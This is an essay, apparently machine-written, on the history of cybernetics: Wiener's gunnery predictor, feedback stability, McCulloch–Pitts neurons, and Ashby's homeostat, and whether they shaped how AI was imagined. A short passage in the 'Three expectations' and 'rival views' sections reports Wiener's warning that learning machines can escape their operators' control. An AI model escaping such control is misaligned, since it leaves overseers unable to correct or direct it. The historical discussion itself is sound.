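# Did the cybernetics of Wiener and Ashby shape how AI was imagined, as a controllable system or as a mind?

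## What cybernetics was, and what it would mean for it to have shaped AI

Cybernetics was the study of control and communication in animals and machines. It took shape in the United States and Britain in the 1940s, when mathematicians, engineers, physiologists and psychiatrists found that they were working on versions of the same problem: how a system can use the result of one action to adjust the next. Engineers called this feedback. A thermostat uses feedback, and the cyberneticians thought that a person reaching for a pencil does too. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener and his circle chose the name in the summer of 1947, from the Greek word for steersman. Wiener's book *Cybernetics* was published on 22 October 1948, according to *A serendipity of mavericks* (Williams, 2024), a history of the movement in Britain.

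Asaro recounts in *An historical essay on cybernetics* that several designers of the first electronic computers also went to cybernetics meetings, and that for years the press called their machines "giant brains". Artificial intelligence (AI) became a field under its own name in 1956. How far cybernetics shaped what people came to expect of AI is disputed.

### The people

Wiener (1894–1964) taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). During the Second World War he and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict an aircraft's path. Wiener's *Cybernetics* (1948) explains that an aeroplane flies at a considerable fraction of a shell's speed, so the gun has to point at where the plane will be when the shell arrives. They treated the flight path as a statistical series and worked out which predictor would make the average squared error smallest. Wiener later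 conceded that the conditions of anti-aircraft fire did not justify special apparatus of this kind. Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* also counts the project a failure, but credits it with leading Wiener to think of purpose as negative feedback, which is feedback that opposes the error. It may have done so because the designers needed to describe the behaviour of the human gunner and the human pilot in the same equations as the machinery.

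Warren McCulloch, an American brain researcher, worked with the young logician Walter Pitts on how networks of nerve cells might carry out logic. John von Neumann, a mathematician at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, was designing computers. In England, the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1903–1972) had published a mechanical theory of adaptation in 1940, eight years before Wiener's book. His homeostat, a machine of four linked units that rewired itself at random until it became stable, passed its first tests in March 1948, according to the University of Illinois Archives.

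W. Grey Walter (1910–1977) recorded brain waves at a neurological institute in Bristol. Between Easter 1948 and Christmas 1949 he built two small wheeled robots, which he called tortoises. Each had a light sensor, a touch sensor and two artificial neurons, and could steer back to its charging station when its battery ran low. In *The Ratio Club*, Husbands and Holland think the tortoises were probably the first autonomous robots on wheels.

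### The feedback loop

Wiener's favourite example was the steering engine of a ship. When the helmsman turns the wheel, the difference between the wheel's position and the tiller's opens a steam valve. The steam moves the tiller, which closes the valve as it comes into line with the wheel. If friction holds the tiller back, the valve stays open and more steam comes in, so the engine works much the same under a light load as under a heavy one, without anyone having to calculate the load in advance.

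Simple arithmetic shows what such a loop can do and how it goes wrong. Suppose a ship is 10 degrees off course and each correction removes a fraction k of the error. Each correction then multiplies the error by (1 − k), so after n corrections the error is 10(1 − k)ⁿ degrees.

| k | Error after successive corrections | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 | Settles smoothly |
| 1.5 | 10, −5, 2.5, −1.25 | Overshoots, then settles |
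| 2 | 10, −10, 10, −10 | Swings for ever |
| 2.2 | 10, −12, 14.4, −17.28 | Swings wider each time |

The error shrinks when k is between 0 and 2. Above 2, the same loop with the same goal drives the ship further off course with each correction, which engineers called hunting.

Delay makes it worse. If each correction uses a reading that is one step old, the new error equals the present error minus k times the previous one. When k = 1.2, current readings bring the ship's error quickly from 10 to −2 to 0.4. With the delayed readings, the errors run 10, 10, −2, −14, −11.6, 5.2, 19.1 and keep growing. The delay shrinks the safe range for k from below 2 to below 1. So a designer who makes a loop correct more forcefully, or lets its information arrive late, can make a steadying device destructive without changing its goal.

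Wiener and Bigelow suspected that voluntary movement runs on a loop of this sort. When a person picks up a pencil, the nervous system keeps reducing the distance left to cover, without the person deciding which muscles to contract. To do this, it needs continuous information about how much distance remains. If they were right, some patients ought to have a loop that corrects too hard. They therefore asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, Wiener's collaborator, whether there was a condition in which a patient who tries to pick up a pencil overshoots and falls into uncontrollable oscillation. Rosenblueth immediately named purpose tremor, which often goes with injury to the cerebellum. The opposite fault was also familiar. Patients whose syphilis has destroyed the sense of where their limbs are cannot pick up the pencil unless sight or some other sense makes up for the loss.

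Wiener took the tremor as "a most significant confirmation" of the theory, which he, Rosenblueth and Bigelow set out in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). The tremor is some evidence for the theory, because by Wiener's account the theory led him and Bigelow to ask the question before they knew the answer. But it isn't strong evidence, because many mechanisms oscillate when damaged, and matching descriptions of the shaking don't establish what causes it.

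In a later and more demanding experiment, in Mexico in 1946, Wiener and Rosenblueth loaded a cat's thigh muscle until a tap would set it contracting rhythmically. They then tried to calculate the rhythm with the methods engineers used to analyze oscillation in servomechanisms. Using a logarithmic scale for nerve impulses, they calculated a rate of about 13.9 contractions a second. The observed rates ranged from 7 to 30 but mostly fell between 12 and 17. Wiener called the agreement excellent, but he held back from full publication and admitted that the further experiments he wanted might end in a refutation.

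### Two meeting places

Wiener and von Neumann first gathered the interested parties at Princeton, late in the winter of 1943–44 as Wiener remembered it. Asaro describes much the same people forming a "Teleological Society" in January 1945, and these accounts probably describe the same event.

The Macy conferences grew out of this group. The Josiah Macy, Jr. Foundation paid for them and held them in New York from 1946 to 1953 (Asaro ends them in March 1952). McCulloch chaired them. At each one, at most about twenty people spent two days together over informal papers and meals. The guests came from well beyond engineering and medicine, and included psychologists and the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson. Mead and Bateson urged Wiener to work on social problems. He declined, arguing that runs of social statistics are too short, and the conditions behind them too changeable,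 for his mathematics to apply. Only the last five conferences left written proceedings (Umpleby 2008, *A Short History of Cybernetics in the United States*).

The British counterpart was a dining club called the Ratio Club. In July 1949 John Bates, a neurologist at the National Hospital in London, wrote to Walter that he knew about fifteen people "who had Wiener's ideas before Wiener's book appeared", and proposed that they meet over a simple meal. He limited membership to such people, and he barred professors so that nobody would feel inhibited. The club first met on 14 September 1949, in a hospital basement, with McCulloch as guest speaker. His talk disappointed several members, but he and the British group became friends and influenced each other's work. In *Warren McCulloch and the British Cyberneticians*, Husbands and Holland trace these friendships largely to that visit.

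The group closed its membership at 21 people, who included Ashby, Walter, the computing pioneer Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked under Turing on wartime codebreaking. Husbands and Holland count 38 known meetings, the last a reunion in 1958. The group focused mainly on brain science, whereas the American group started out more mathematical and then spread into the social sciences.

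*The origins of British cybernetics* (Holland and Husbands, 2011) contrasts the later Macy meetings, which reached outsiders through published transcripts, with the Ratio Club, which kept no detailed record and influenced others through its members' careers. Anyone looking for British influence therefore has to rely on letters, notebooks and recollections, and will probably miss some of it.

| Year | Event | Source |
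|---|---|---|
| 1943 | Papers appear on purpose as feedback and on nerve cells as logic | Umpleby |
| 1946 | The Macy conferences begin | Umpleby |
| 1947 | Wiener's circle chooses the name "cybernetics" | Wiener |
| 1948 | Ashby tests the homeostat; Wiener publishes *Cybernetics* | University of Illinois Archives; Williams |
| 1949 | Bates founds the Ratio Club | Husbands and Holland |
| 1950 | Wiener publishes *The Human Use of Human Beings*, for general readers | Wiener |
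| 1952 | Ashby demonstrates the homeostat at the ninth Macy conference | University of Illinois Archives |
| 1953 | The Macy conferences end | Umpleby |
| 1956 | AI researchers meet at Dartmouth College | Umpleby |
| 1958 | The Ratio Club holds its reunion | Husbands and Holland |
| 1961 | Wiener adds a chapter on learning machines to *Cybernetics* | Wiener |

Wiener died in Stockholm on 18 March 1964.

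### Three expectations

The question of whether cybernetics shaped the way people imagined AI runs together three expectations that need separate answers.

People may expect a machine to become a mind. Turing was thinking along these lines in 1946, when he wrote to Ashby that in his work on a new computer he was less interested in practical calculation than in "producing models of the action of the brain". Walter went further in public. One of his tortoises flickered and jigged in front of a mirror, and he argued that the same behaviour in an animal might be taken as evidence of some self-awareness.

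People may instead expect a machine to stay a regulated system, one that holds some quantity within limits and does nothing else of interest. The standard example is the steam-engine governor. But people can have both expectations of the same machine, since Walter's tortoise was also a device for keeping a battery charged. For Ashby the two were nearly the same, because he thought the brain itself was a kind of regulator.

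Or people may expect the machine to escape regulation, which can mean two different things. A loop with k = 2.2 escapes by failing at its own goal, and an engineer can fix it by lowering k. A learning machine can escape while succeeding at its goal. In 1961 Wiener described a checkers program by Arthur Samuel of IBM that revised how it scored positions based on games won and lost, and could beat Samuel after 10 to 20 hours of learning. It won by means that Samuel had not put in, and a stability calculation would reveal no fault.

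People often treat evidence about one expectation as evidence about another. For example, journalists' use of the phrase "giant brain" shows that they took up the idea of a machine mind, but it isn't evidence about whether anyone learned to fear losing control of one.

### The rival views

On one view, cybernetics made machines look like minds by describing purpose and thought in terms that a machine could satisfy. Another reading, based on Ashby's homeostat, is that his work presents intelligence as keeping balance. Ashby's later theory supports a third position, that control depends on the range of responses available to a regulator. Wiener warned that machines that learn can escape the control of the people who run them, and some people now trace research on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users want, to that warning.

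Others argue instead that AI began by rejecting cybernetics. Umpleby says that the people studying the brain and the people writing programs split at Dartmouth and had little contact afterwards. Asaro, by contrast, says that cybernetics gave rise to AI. The two accounts are partly compatible, since Umpleby also lists AI among the descendants of Turing's and von Neumann's cybernetics, and AI could inherit ideas from researchers it had split from. Finally, some sceptics doubt that cybernetics was ever distinct enough to have had much effect.

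### What would count as influence

Similarities between cybernetics and AI prove little on their own, because feedback can be found almost anywhere. A claim that cybernetics influenced AI needs evidence of how its ideas reached the field.

Documented reading is one such route. Ashby wrote to the Cambridge psychologist Kenneth Craik in 1944 after reading Craik's book on thought as a working model of the world. Teaching is another, and John Westcott, later of the Ratio Club, spent a year in Wiener's laboratory. Citation is easier to count but harder to interpret, because authors cite out of courtesy and leave out what they have absorbed. Umpleby complains that writers on complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute reinvent cybernetic ideas and rarely refer to the older work, which could mean that they forgot the source or that they found the ideas independently. Funding matters because it determines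 which lines of work survive. In the early 1970s Congress restricted military funding to research with a military purpose, and the leading American cybernetics laboratory, at the University of Illinois, lost its government support. Reused method is the most convincing evidence because it is visible in the published work. For example, Wiener applied the servo engineers' calculation to a cat's leg, which a shared intellectual mood could not explain.

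The hardest test of whether cybernetics shaped AI is what would probably have happened without it. The cyberneticians' own evidence complicates the case for influence, because it shows that others were reaching similar ideas. Bates could gather a roomful of people who had reached Wiener's ideas without his book. Craik had argued in 1943 that a man-made device could in principle share the mind's power of prediction. Wiener granted that several people, including Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories, had thought of the statistical measure of information at about the same time. He had recommended an electronic, binary and automatic design for computers in 1940, but he disclaimed sole credit for that too, because similar ideas were already circulating.

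In a notebook entry, *Cybernetics* (1996), the statistician Cosma Shalizi calls the subject a science that seems to have dissolved into the others. He argues that control works differently in animals, machines and societies, and that what they share is very general and by now widely known. In 2021 he called this "a little harsh", having found that people often lacked even the basic ideas where they would have been useful. His objection counts strongly against any claim that the world owes the general idea of feedback to Wiener, but much less against claims about a particular technique or warning, where papers and letters can show who had it first and who took it up.

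## The view that cybernetics made machines look like minds

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy makes perhaps the boldest claim for the influence of cybernetics. In *The Mechanization of the Mind* (2000), he argues that Wiener and his circle mechanised the mind, rather than humanising the machine by crediting circuits with feelings and intentions. In his account, they redescribed purpose and reasoning as things a machine could do, so a mind made of metal was no longer a contradiction. Dupuy also holds that researchers in AI and cognitive science, which studies the mind as a processor of information, took over this assumption and then behaved as if cybernetics had never existed.

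Shalizi's complaint that everybody knows about feedback does little to weaken this claim, because the new descriptions of purpose and reasoning can be traced to specific people and dates. In one of the two most important papers, both from 1943, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow described purpose as a relation between what a thing receives and what it does, which can be observed from outside. In the other, McCulloch and Pitts described the internal workings of reasoning as a network of cells that switch one another on and off.

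### The anti-aircraft predictor

The purpose paper came out of Wiener's work on gunnery. Galison (1994) recounts in *The Ontology of the Enemy* that on 20 September 1940, with Britain under air attack, Wiener wrote to Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, hoping for "some corner of activity" in which he could be useful. A heavy shell could take 20 seconds to reach its target, and existing predictors assumed that the plane would fly straight until then.

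In *Statistical Method of Prediction in Fire Control*, his final report on the project, Wiener (1942) explains why this was hard to improve. He first tried circuits that shifted a signal forward in time. Circuits that accurately predicted a straight course overshot enormously when the target turned, while those that remained stable through a turn predicted badly. He therefore looked for the compromise with the smallest average squared error.

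Wiener knew that the average squared error was a poor measure of gunnery. By his reckoning, a shell that bursts within 40 yards of a plane destroys it, and one that bursts over 100 yards away is as useless as one a mile off. But under this measure the mile counts as a far worse miss, and cutting an error from 20 yards to 15 counts as an improvement, even though both are hits. He used it because he could find no more accurate measure that was mathematically tractable.

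His formula predicted the plane's position 20 seconds ahead from its positions over the last ten seconds:

x̂ₙ₊₂₀ = Y₀xₙ + Y₁xₙ₋₁ + … + Y₁₀xₙ₋₁₀

xₙ is the plane's present position along one axis, xₙ₋₁ is its position a second ago, and the Ys are weights that Wiener calculated from how strongly the plane's movements correlated with its movements a few seconds later. A straight-line forecast has the same form. It adds twice the distance covered in the last ten seconds to the present position, giving 3xₙ − 2xₙ₋₁₀. A plane that was at 1,000 yards ten seconds ago and is at 2,000 yards now should be at 4,000 yards when the shell arrives. But if the reading of its present position is off by 30 yards, the forecast is off by 90 yards and the shell misses. Wiener wanted the weights that would minimize the average error caused by such misreadings and by the plane's irregular movements.

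To produce tracks for testing the method, Wiener and Bigelow used an apparatus Bigelow had built, in which clockwork moved a spot of light across a wall and a person chased it with a second spot. The control set the second spot's speed instead of its position and was deliberately made to feel misleading in the hand, so nobody could follow the target accurately. The machine then predicted each run from the statistics of earlier ones. *Merging the Natural with the Artificial* (Malapi-Nelson, 2015) quotes the diary of a visiting mathematician, George Stibitz, who found the machine's behaviour "positively uncanny" when it predicted one second ahead. Warren Weaver, who supervised the project, threatened to bring a hacksaw on his next visit and look for hidden wires in the table legs.

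Wiener's predictor did worse on real flights. The Army's Anti-Aircraft Artillery Board gave him recordings of two, flights 303 and 304. Predicting 20 seconds ahead, he found no substantial improvement over a simpler "memory-point" method or over existing practice. Hendrik Bode of Bell Laboratories had meanwhile designed a rival predictor that used no statistics and recalculated the plane's course every ten seconds. According to Malapi-Nelson, Wiener's machine did barely better than Bode's on flight 303 and slightly worse on flight 304, and Wiener didn't recommend building it. The officials who circulated Wiener's report agreed that these applications had no practical importance, though they expected the general theory to find other uses.

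### Galison's reading: the pilot as the model for everyone

The historian Peter Galison thinks that Wiener got his picture of the human being from the failed machine. In Najafi and Galison's interview *The Ontology of the Enemy* (2003), he explains that the gunner can't question the enemy pilot and has only the plane's movement to go on. If the plane rocks from side to side every two seconds, the cause may be a gust of wind, a design fault or the pilot's habit, but the gunner doesn't need to know which in order to aim. Pilot and plane become one black box, known only by its inputs and outputs. The gunner also has delays and habits, so Wiener treated both friend and enemy, and then people in general, as servomechanisms, devices that correct their own errors.

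Najafi and Galison give evidence for that last step. In November 1944 the Harvard psychologist Edwin Boring asked Wiener whether other mental properties could be explained the way intention had been. Wiener invited him to send a list, and Boring sent 14, with "generalization" and "abstraction" added later. Wiener was reducing the mind to circuits one property at a time, as Dupuy's thesis would predict.

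Historians disagree about whom the person in Bigelow's apparatus represented. Malapi-Nelson thinks it was a gunner chasing a plane, and criticises Galison for saying it was a pilot. Wiener's report supports Galison, because it describes the apparatus as a way of generating curves like an aeroplane's track. Either way, the apparatus was weak evidence about human nature. Someone told to chase a light with a sluggish control has little to do except correct errors, so Wiener and Bigelow had partly built the likeness to a servomechanism into the task. They also found no general law of human behaviour. By Galison's account, data from one pilot were of little use for predicting another, and the predictor worked only a couple of seconds ahead.

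Galison is more convincing on how Wiener came to generalise than on whether the war was necessary for it. Rosenblueth came through physiology, as the chief collaborator of Walter Cannon, who coined the word homeostasis for the way a body keeps its temperature and chemistry steady. *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, an early account of the movement, traces the purpose paper to a combination of Cannon's physiology and Wiener's communication engineering. Galison himself says that as a historian he would never claim that something couldn't have happened otherwise. He adds that thousands of engineers came out of the war with experience of feedback and black boxes, so Wiener had readers who understood him at once. That probably explains the spread of the idea better than its origin.

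### Purpose, divided step by step

Rosenblueth presented the argument in New York in May 1942, at a small meeting that McCulloch, Mead and Bateson attended. The paper, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, appeared in January 1943. Mead later called it "the first great paper on cybernetics", in an interview quoted in Gaian Systems' *Organism and Artifact*.

Rosenblueth and colleagues begin with any object and its surroundings. Output is a change that the object produces in the surroundings, and input is an outside event that changes the object. Behaviour is any change of the object with respect to its surroundings. They deliberately leave out what is inside the object. Then they divide behaviour into two classes, keep one, and divide it again.

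| Division | Test | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Active or passive | Does the object supply the energy for its own response? | A thrown object and a soaring bird are passive |
| Purposeful or random | Can an observer interpret the act as directed to a goal? | A homing torpedo is purposeful; a roulette wheel is random |
| With or without feedback | Do signals from the goal correct the act while it is going on? | The torpedo corrects itself; a striking snake is too fast to |
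| Predictive or not | Does the object aim at where the target will be? | A cat heads off a running mouse; an amoeba merely follows |
| Order of prediction | How many paths must the object foresee? | The cat foresees one; someone throwing a stone at a moving target foresees two |

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. It does not count every machine as purposeful. A clock's designer has a purpose, but the clock's hands do not move toward any final state, and a person can fire a gun at random. A torpedo that homes on a ship is purposeful because the goal guides its movement.

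The word "teleology" in the title means explanation by ends. It had a poor reputation among scientists because it seemed to make a later event, the goal, the cause of an earlier one. Rosenblueth and colleagues avoid this problem by using the word only for behaviour controlled by negative feedback. The torpedo's rudder turns because of its present error, not because of the future explosion. This was a gain because an engineer can measure the error.

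Their broader notion of purpose is much less secure, because they use three standards for it. Their definition depends on how an observer may interpret an act, but they call purpose in voluntary action "a physiological fact". They also say that the torpedo is intrinsically purposeful, however anyone interprets it. They concede that the definition is so vague that it is largely meaningless operationally, but they keep the concept because they find it useful.

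Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow claim less about minds in "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" than the paper's reputation suggests. They report that no qualitative difference between organisms and machines has appeared "so far", and that the same broad classes of behaviour fit both. But they also note that no existing machine can write a Sanskrit–Mandarin dictionary, and that a robot built with the parts then available would have only rudimentary learning and memory. They find deep differences in internal structure too. A television builds its image by scanning one point at a time, at great speed, while a human eye uses some 6.5 million cones and 115 million rods simultaneously. They don't discuss consciousness at all. This fits Dupuy's view that cybernetics mechanised the mind, because they put a person lifting a glass in the same category as a torpedo without attributing an inner life to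 the torpedo.

### The nerve cell as a logical switch

McCulloch and Pitts supplied the internal mechanism that the purpose paper had left out. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943), they imagined a nerve cell so simple that logic could describe it completely. Time moves in steps, and at each step a cell either fires or stays silent. It fires if, at the previous step, the number of excitatory inputs that fired reached a fixed threshold and no inhibitory input fired.

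Three such cells give the basic operations of logic. The two inputs are a and b, with 1 for firing and 0 for silence. For AND, both inputs excite a cell with threshold 2. For OR, they excite a cell with threshold 1. For NOT, a helper that fires at every step excites a cell with threshold 1, and input a inhibits that cell.

| a | b | Active inputs | AND (threshold 2) | OR (threshold 1) | NOT a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
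| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Cells can also feed other cells. Suppose a network should fire when exactly one of the two inputs, a and b, fires. One cell is excited by a and inhibited by b, a second is excited by b and inhibited by a, and both excite a third with threshold 1. If a alone fires, the first cell fires one step later and the third a step after that. If both inputs fire, each inhibits the cell that the other excites, so the third does not fire.

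McCulloch and Pitts proved that for any condition on which inputs fired at which recent steps, written with AND, OR and NOT, there is a network without loops whose last cell fires exactly when the condition holds. The network needs the helper cell if the condition can hold when every input is silent. They also proved the converse, that logic of this kind can describe whatever a network without loops does. In a network with loops, a signal can circulate, so the network can register that something happened at some time in the past without registering when. They also stated, without giving a full proof, that a network with an unlimited tape to read and write could compute whatever can be computed by a Turing machine, the abstract computer that Turing had described in 1936.

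The proofs depend on five assumptions about nerve cells: a cell fires fully or not at all; a fixed number of inputs sets it off, regardless of its recent activity; the only delay that matters is at the junctions between cells; one inhibiting signal blocks a cell completely; and the wiring never changes. Real nerve cells break at least some of these rules, and learning seems to break the last one. McCulloch and Pitts knew this, and argued that for any network that learns there is a fixed network, with loops, that behaves the same. But they warned that this formal equivalence doesn't explain what the cells actually do. In later neural networks, the strengths of the connections could change.

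Brain scientists criticized the model at the Hixon Symposium in California in 1948. Karl Lashley objected that the brain is always active, and that a stimulus modifies this activity rather than starting up idle nerve cells. Ralph Gerard thought that chemical and hormonal influences across many cells might matter as much as individual switches. These objections count against the network as a description of the brain, but they don't affect the theorem. Dupuy's case depends more on the theorem, since a machine mind would need only to do what a brain does.

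At the same symposium, von Neumann explained both the theorem's importance and its limit. He argued that if people can describe a behaviour completely and unambiguously in words, some finite network of these cells can produce it. A sceptic who says that no machine could do some particular thing therefore has to say exactly what the thing is, and that description provides the plan for the machine. But von Neumann doubted that every mental ability has such a description shorter than the network itself. People see at once that two crooked drawings are both triangles, but nobody could write down everything that this ability covers.

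The claim that thought is mechanical therefore assumes that thinking has a finite and exact description, which McCulloch and Pitts didn't prove. Cyberneticians sometimes relied on the Church–Turing thesis to support this assumption, and at times they presented the thesis as an established fact. It holds that a Turing machine can carry out any step-by-step procedure. But even if that is true, it applies only to procedures, and the dispute was about whether the mind works by procedures. McCulloch and Pitts did make it possible to answer a vague doubt about machines by asking for an exact description of what a machine supposedly couldn't do.

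The idea also entered computing. Von Neumann's *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC* (1945) set out the design of a computer that stores its program in memory. It cites McCulloch and Pitts and uses their simplified neurons to describe the computer's circuits.

### Taylor's objection and the reply

Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, thought that far too many things counted as purposeful under the purpose paper's definitions. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Taylor (1950) explains that he returned to the paper because the success of cybernetics had given it a significance that wasn't apparent in 1943. He notes that if behaviour is any change relative to the surroundings, a still object behaves whenever things move around it. The definition of purpose depends on the word "correlation", which Rosenblueth and colleagues never define, so he reads it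 in the ordinary sense of having some mutual relationship.

On that reading, counterexamples are easy to find, and Najafi and Galison relay three of Taylor's. A clock runs for years and breaks down at midnight on New Year's Eve. A brick falls off a building and kills a passer-by. Somebody adds lead to the rim of a roulette wheel, which "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" had used as its example of a purposeless machine. Each case ends in a definite relation to another object or event, so each seems to qualify as purposeful.

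Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. They accept that the loaded wheel is purposeful, but call it passive, whereas a guided missile is active. This answer weakened their case, because in 1943 they had divided only active behaviour into purposeful and random. Calling a passive wheel purposeful stretched the word to cover more things, which was what Taylor had complained of.

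Rosenblueth and Wiener made a better argument with an example, quoted in *The Things We Do*, a later book on feedback and behaviour, in which a car pursues a man. An observer can judge that the car is after him without knowing whether a human driver or mechanical controls are steering it. If the observer would call the pursuit purposeful in one case, Rosenblueth and Wiener saw no scientific reason not to call it purposeful in the other.

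Taylor replied again, granting that they had removed some difficulties. He now gave his own account, in which purposeful behaviour involves a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, though the agent needn't be conscious of either. He added that people don't have to watch themselves to find out what they are trying to do. He suspected that observers can identify a machine's goal only by tacitly relying on the purposes of the people who made it.

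Taylor was right that the broad definition excludes almost nothing. But the narrower one, purpose as control by negative feedback, excludes all three of his examples, because none of them compensates when disturbed. The brick doesn't swerve if the passer-by steps aside. If someone stops the clock for an hour in November, it doesn't make up the time so as to break down at midnight. Lead in the rim makes the wheel favour some numbers, but the wheel doesn't push back harder the further it is from them. The torpedo does compensate, turning when the ship turns.

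Taylor's suspicion about goals is harder to dismiss. A torpedo that steers by engine noise will chase a decoy that makes the same noise. Its builders wanted to sink a ship, but the feedback loop shows only that the torpedo closes in on noise, not which of these is its own purpose. So Rosenblueth and Wiener had a workable account of goal-seeking but not of wanting. To get from their torpedo to a mind, a reader has to accept that wanting is just goal-seeking. Some philosophers did accept this. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990) still defends the feedback account against behaviourists who had tried to ban purpose from science.

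Taylor also found that the American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had put forward a virtually identical thesis in 1917, citing the thermostat and the steam-engine governor. Cybernetics therefore can't have originated the idea that a machine could have a purpose. Rosenblueth and colleagues added a classification, working torpedoes and a large audience of engineers. McCulloch and Pitts have a better claim to novelty, because no earlier writer had shown how to build a network of idealised nerve cells for any given logical condition.

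### The "electronic brain" in the press

Most people met the idea of a machine mind in newspapers, which were describing computers as brains about two years before Wiener published *Cybernetics*. *The New York Times* had already called one of Bush's calculators a "thinking machine" in 1927. When the American army showed its ENIAC computer to reporters in February 1946, they wrote of a giant brain. That autumn Lord Mountbatten gave a speech in London about an "electronic brain", and *The Times* took up the phrase. Within days the physicist Douglas Hartree, who had used ENIAC, wrote to the paper that the term was misleading because the machine could only follow instructions that people had thought out for it.

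The book then gave the talk a theory and made Wiener its spokesman. *Time* covered it on 27 December 1948. About two or three years later, the magazine's *Come the Revolution* described how Wiener had gone from a "longhair" with a new word to a "prophet" among hard-headed businessmen. They came to hear him at a dinner of the Society for the Advancement of Management in New York, and many of them agreed that his "cybernetic revolution" had already begun. The managers probably cared more about automatic factories than about whether a machine could have a mind.

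The press meanwhile kept calling computers brains, without much help from him. In 1949 Edmund Berkeley, who had worked with the computers at Harvard, published *Giant Brains, or Machines That Think*, a popular guide to the big calculators. *Time*'s cover of 23 January 1950 showed Harvard's Mark III computer with an eye, arms and a naval cap, and raised the question of whether man could build a superman. To write about a giant brain, reporters needed only a large machine that did sums faster than people, and they could go and see one.

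Wiener's book is unlikely to have started the talk of electronic brains, because the phrase was in use before the book appeared, and Hartree had dismissed it in 1946 as a mistake about arithmetic. Cybernetics may still have influenced the language indirectly, since von Neumann's 1945 report had already compared the parts of a computer to nerve cells. Wiener's discussion of purpose and nerve networks also gave readers reasons to think that the phrase might be literally true. He used it himself in a 1953 article, "The electronic brain and the next industrial revolution".

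## Ashby's self-adjusting machine, and whether it was a model of mind

In January 1949 *Time* called Ashby's homeostat "the closest thing to a synthetic brain so far designed by man". The machine had four magnets, and all it did was bring them back to the middle when something pushed them away. It did no arithmetic, unlike the calculators that reporters had been calling brains.

Ashby thought self-adjustment was closer to what a brain does than arithmetic is. *Design for a Brain* (Ashby, 1952) starts with a kitten that meets a fire for the first time. The kitten may walk almost into the flames, spit at them or dab at them with a paw, but later it sits where it is neither too hot nor too cold. Ashby wanted to know how a mechanism could improve its own behaviour like this without anyone adjusting it.

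### How the homeostat worked

Ashby built the bulky machine from military surplus parts, according to the British Library (2016). It had four identical units, each topped by a pivoted magnet carrying a wire that dipped into a trough of water. The voltage varied along the trough, so the position of the wire determined the unit's output current. The current was zero when the magnet was in the middle and grew as the magnet swung to either side.

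Each unit sent its current to the other three, and each magnet turned under the sum of the currents that reached it. Every connection had one control for the direction of the push and another for its strength. If x₁ to x₄ are the magnets' distances from the centre, Ashby's equation for the first magnet is

dx₁/dt = a₁₁x₁ + a₁₂x₂ + a₁₃x₃ + a₁₄x₄

The left side is the speed at which the magnet moves. Each a is a setting between −1 and +1, where a₁₂ is the effect of unit 2 on unit 1, and a₁₁ is the effect of unit 1 on itself. The other three magnets have equations of the same form.

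With some settings, the magnets settle in the middle and resist being pushed aside. With others, each movement adds to the next, and the magnets swing outwards faster and faster. So far this is ordinary feedback, which works only if somebody has chosen the settings well.

Ashby added a second loop that changed the settings of the first. He gave each unit a stepping switch with 25 positions and wired each position with settings from a published table of random numbers, without working out which positions would succeed. When a unit's magnet swung about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closed and the switch moved to the next position every two or three seconds until the magnet came back inside the limit. The four switches together had 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations of positions.

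The process is simplest in a single unit wired back to itself. Its equation is dx/dt = ax, so the magnet returns to the centre if a is negative and moves away from it if a is positive. Ashby reversed the connection by hand, which made a stable setting unstable. The magnet crossed the limit, the switch moved one step, and the new setting happened to be stable. He reversed the connection again, and this time the first three settings failed and the fourth was stable.

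Ashby also tried complications he hadn't thought of when he built the machine. In one test he joined two magnets with a light glass fibre, so they could only move together. The system became unstable, and the switches stepped until it settled again. When he lifted the fibre away, it became unstable once more. The machine had adapted to the fibre without containing any description of it.

Ashby called this property ultrastability. An ordinary stable system corrects disturbances with fixed settings, whereas an ultrastable one also changes its settings when they fail and keeps the first that work. He compared it with an aeroplane's automatic pilot. If a mechanic connects an ordinary one to the ailerons backwards, it keeps increasing any small roll. An ultrastable pilot would also increase the roll at first, but the growing roll would trip switches that changed its settings until one levelled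 the plane, provided the plane had enough height to recover.

### How long the search takes

How much height the plane needs depends on how many of the settings work. Suppose that a fraction p of them is stable and that each trial is independent of the last. Let A be the average number of trials. The first trial always happens. With probability 1 − p it fails, and the search is back where it began, with an average of A trials still to go. So

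A = 1 + (1 − p)A, which gives A = 1/p.

Ashby gets the same answer by adding up an infinite series. For the single unit, with settings spread evenly on either side of zero, about half the settings are stable and the average is two trials. If one setting in ten is stable, the average is ten trials, which would take the homeostat about 20 to 30 seconds.

Finding a setting takes far longer when it has to meet several demands at once. Ashby imagined a system that takes one second on average to find a setting for one environment, where one setting in ten is suitable. Each further environment that the same setting must suit multiplies the time by ten, so three environments take about a minute and a half, and twenty take 3.2 billion centuries.

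He then compared three ways of arranging a system of N = 1,000 parts, each with a probability p = ½ of becoming stable in any given second.

| How the parts must succeed | Average time | Result for 1,000 parts |
|---|---|---|
| All in the same second | 1/pᴺ | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ seconds, or about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries |
| One after another | N/p | 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes |
| Separately, side by side | Roughly 1/p | About 2 seconds for a typical part |

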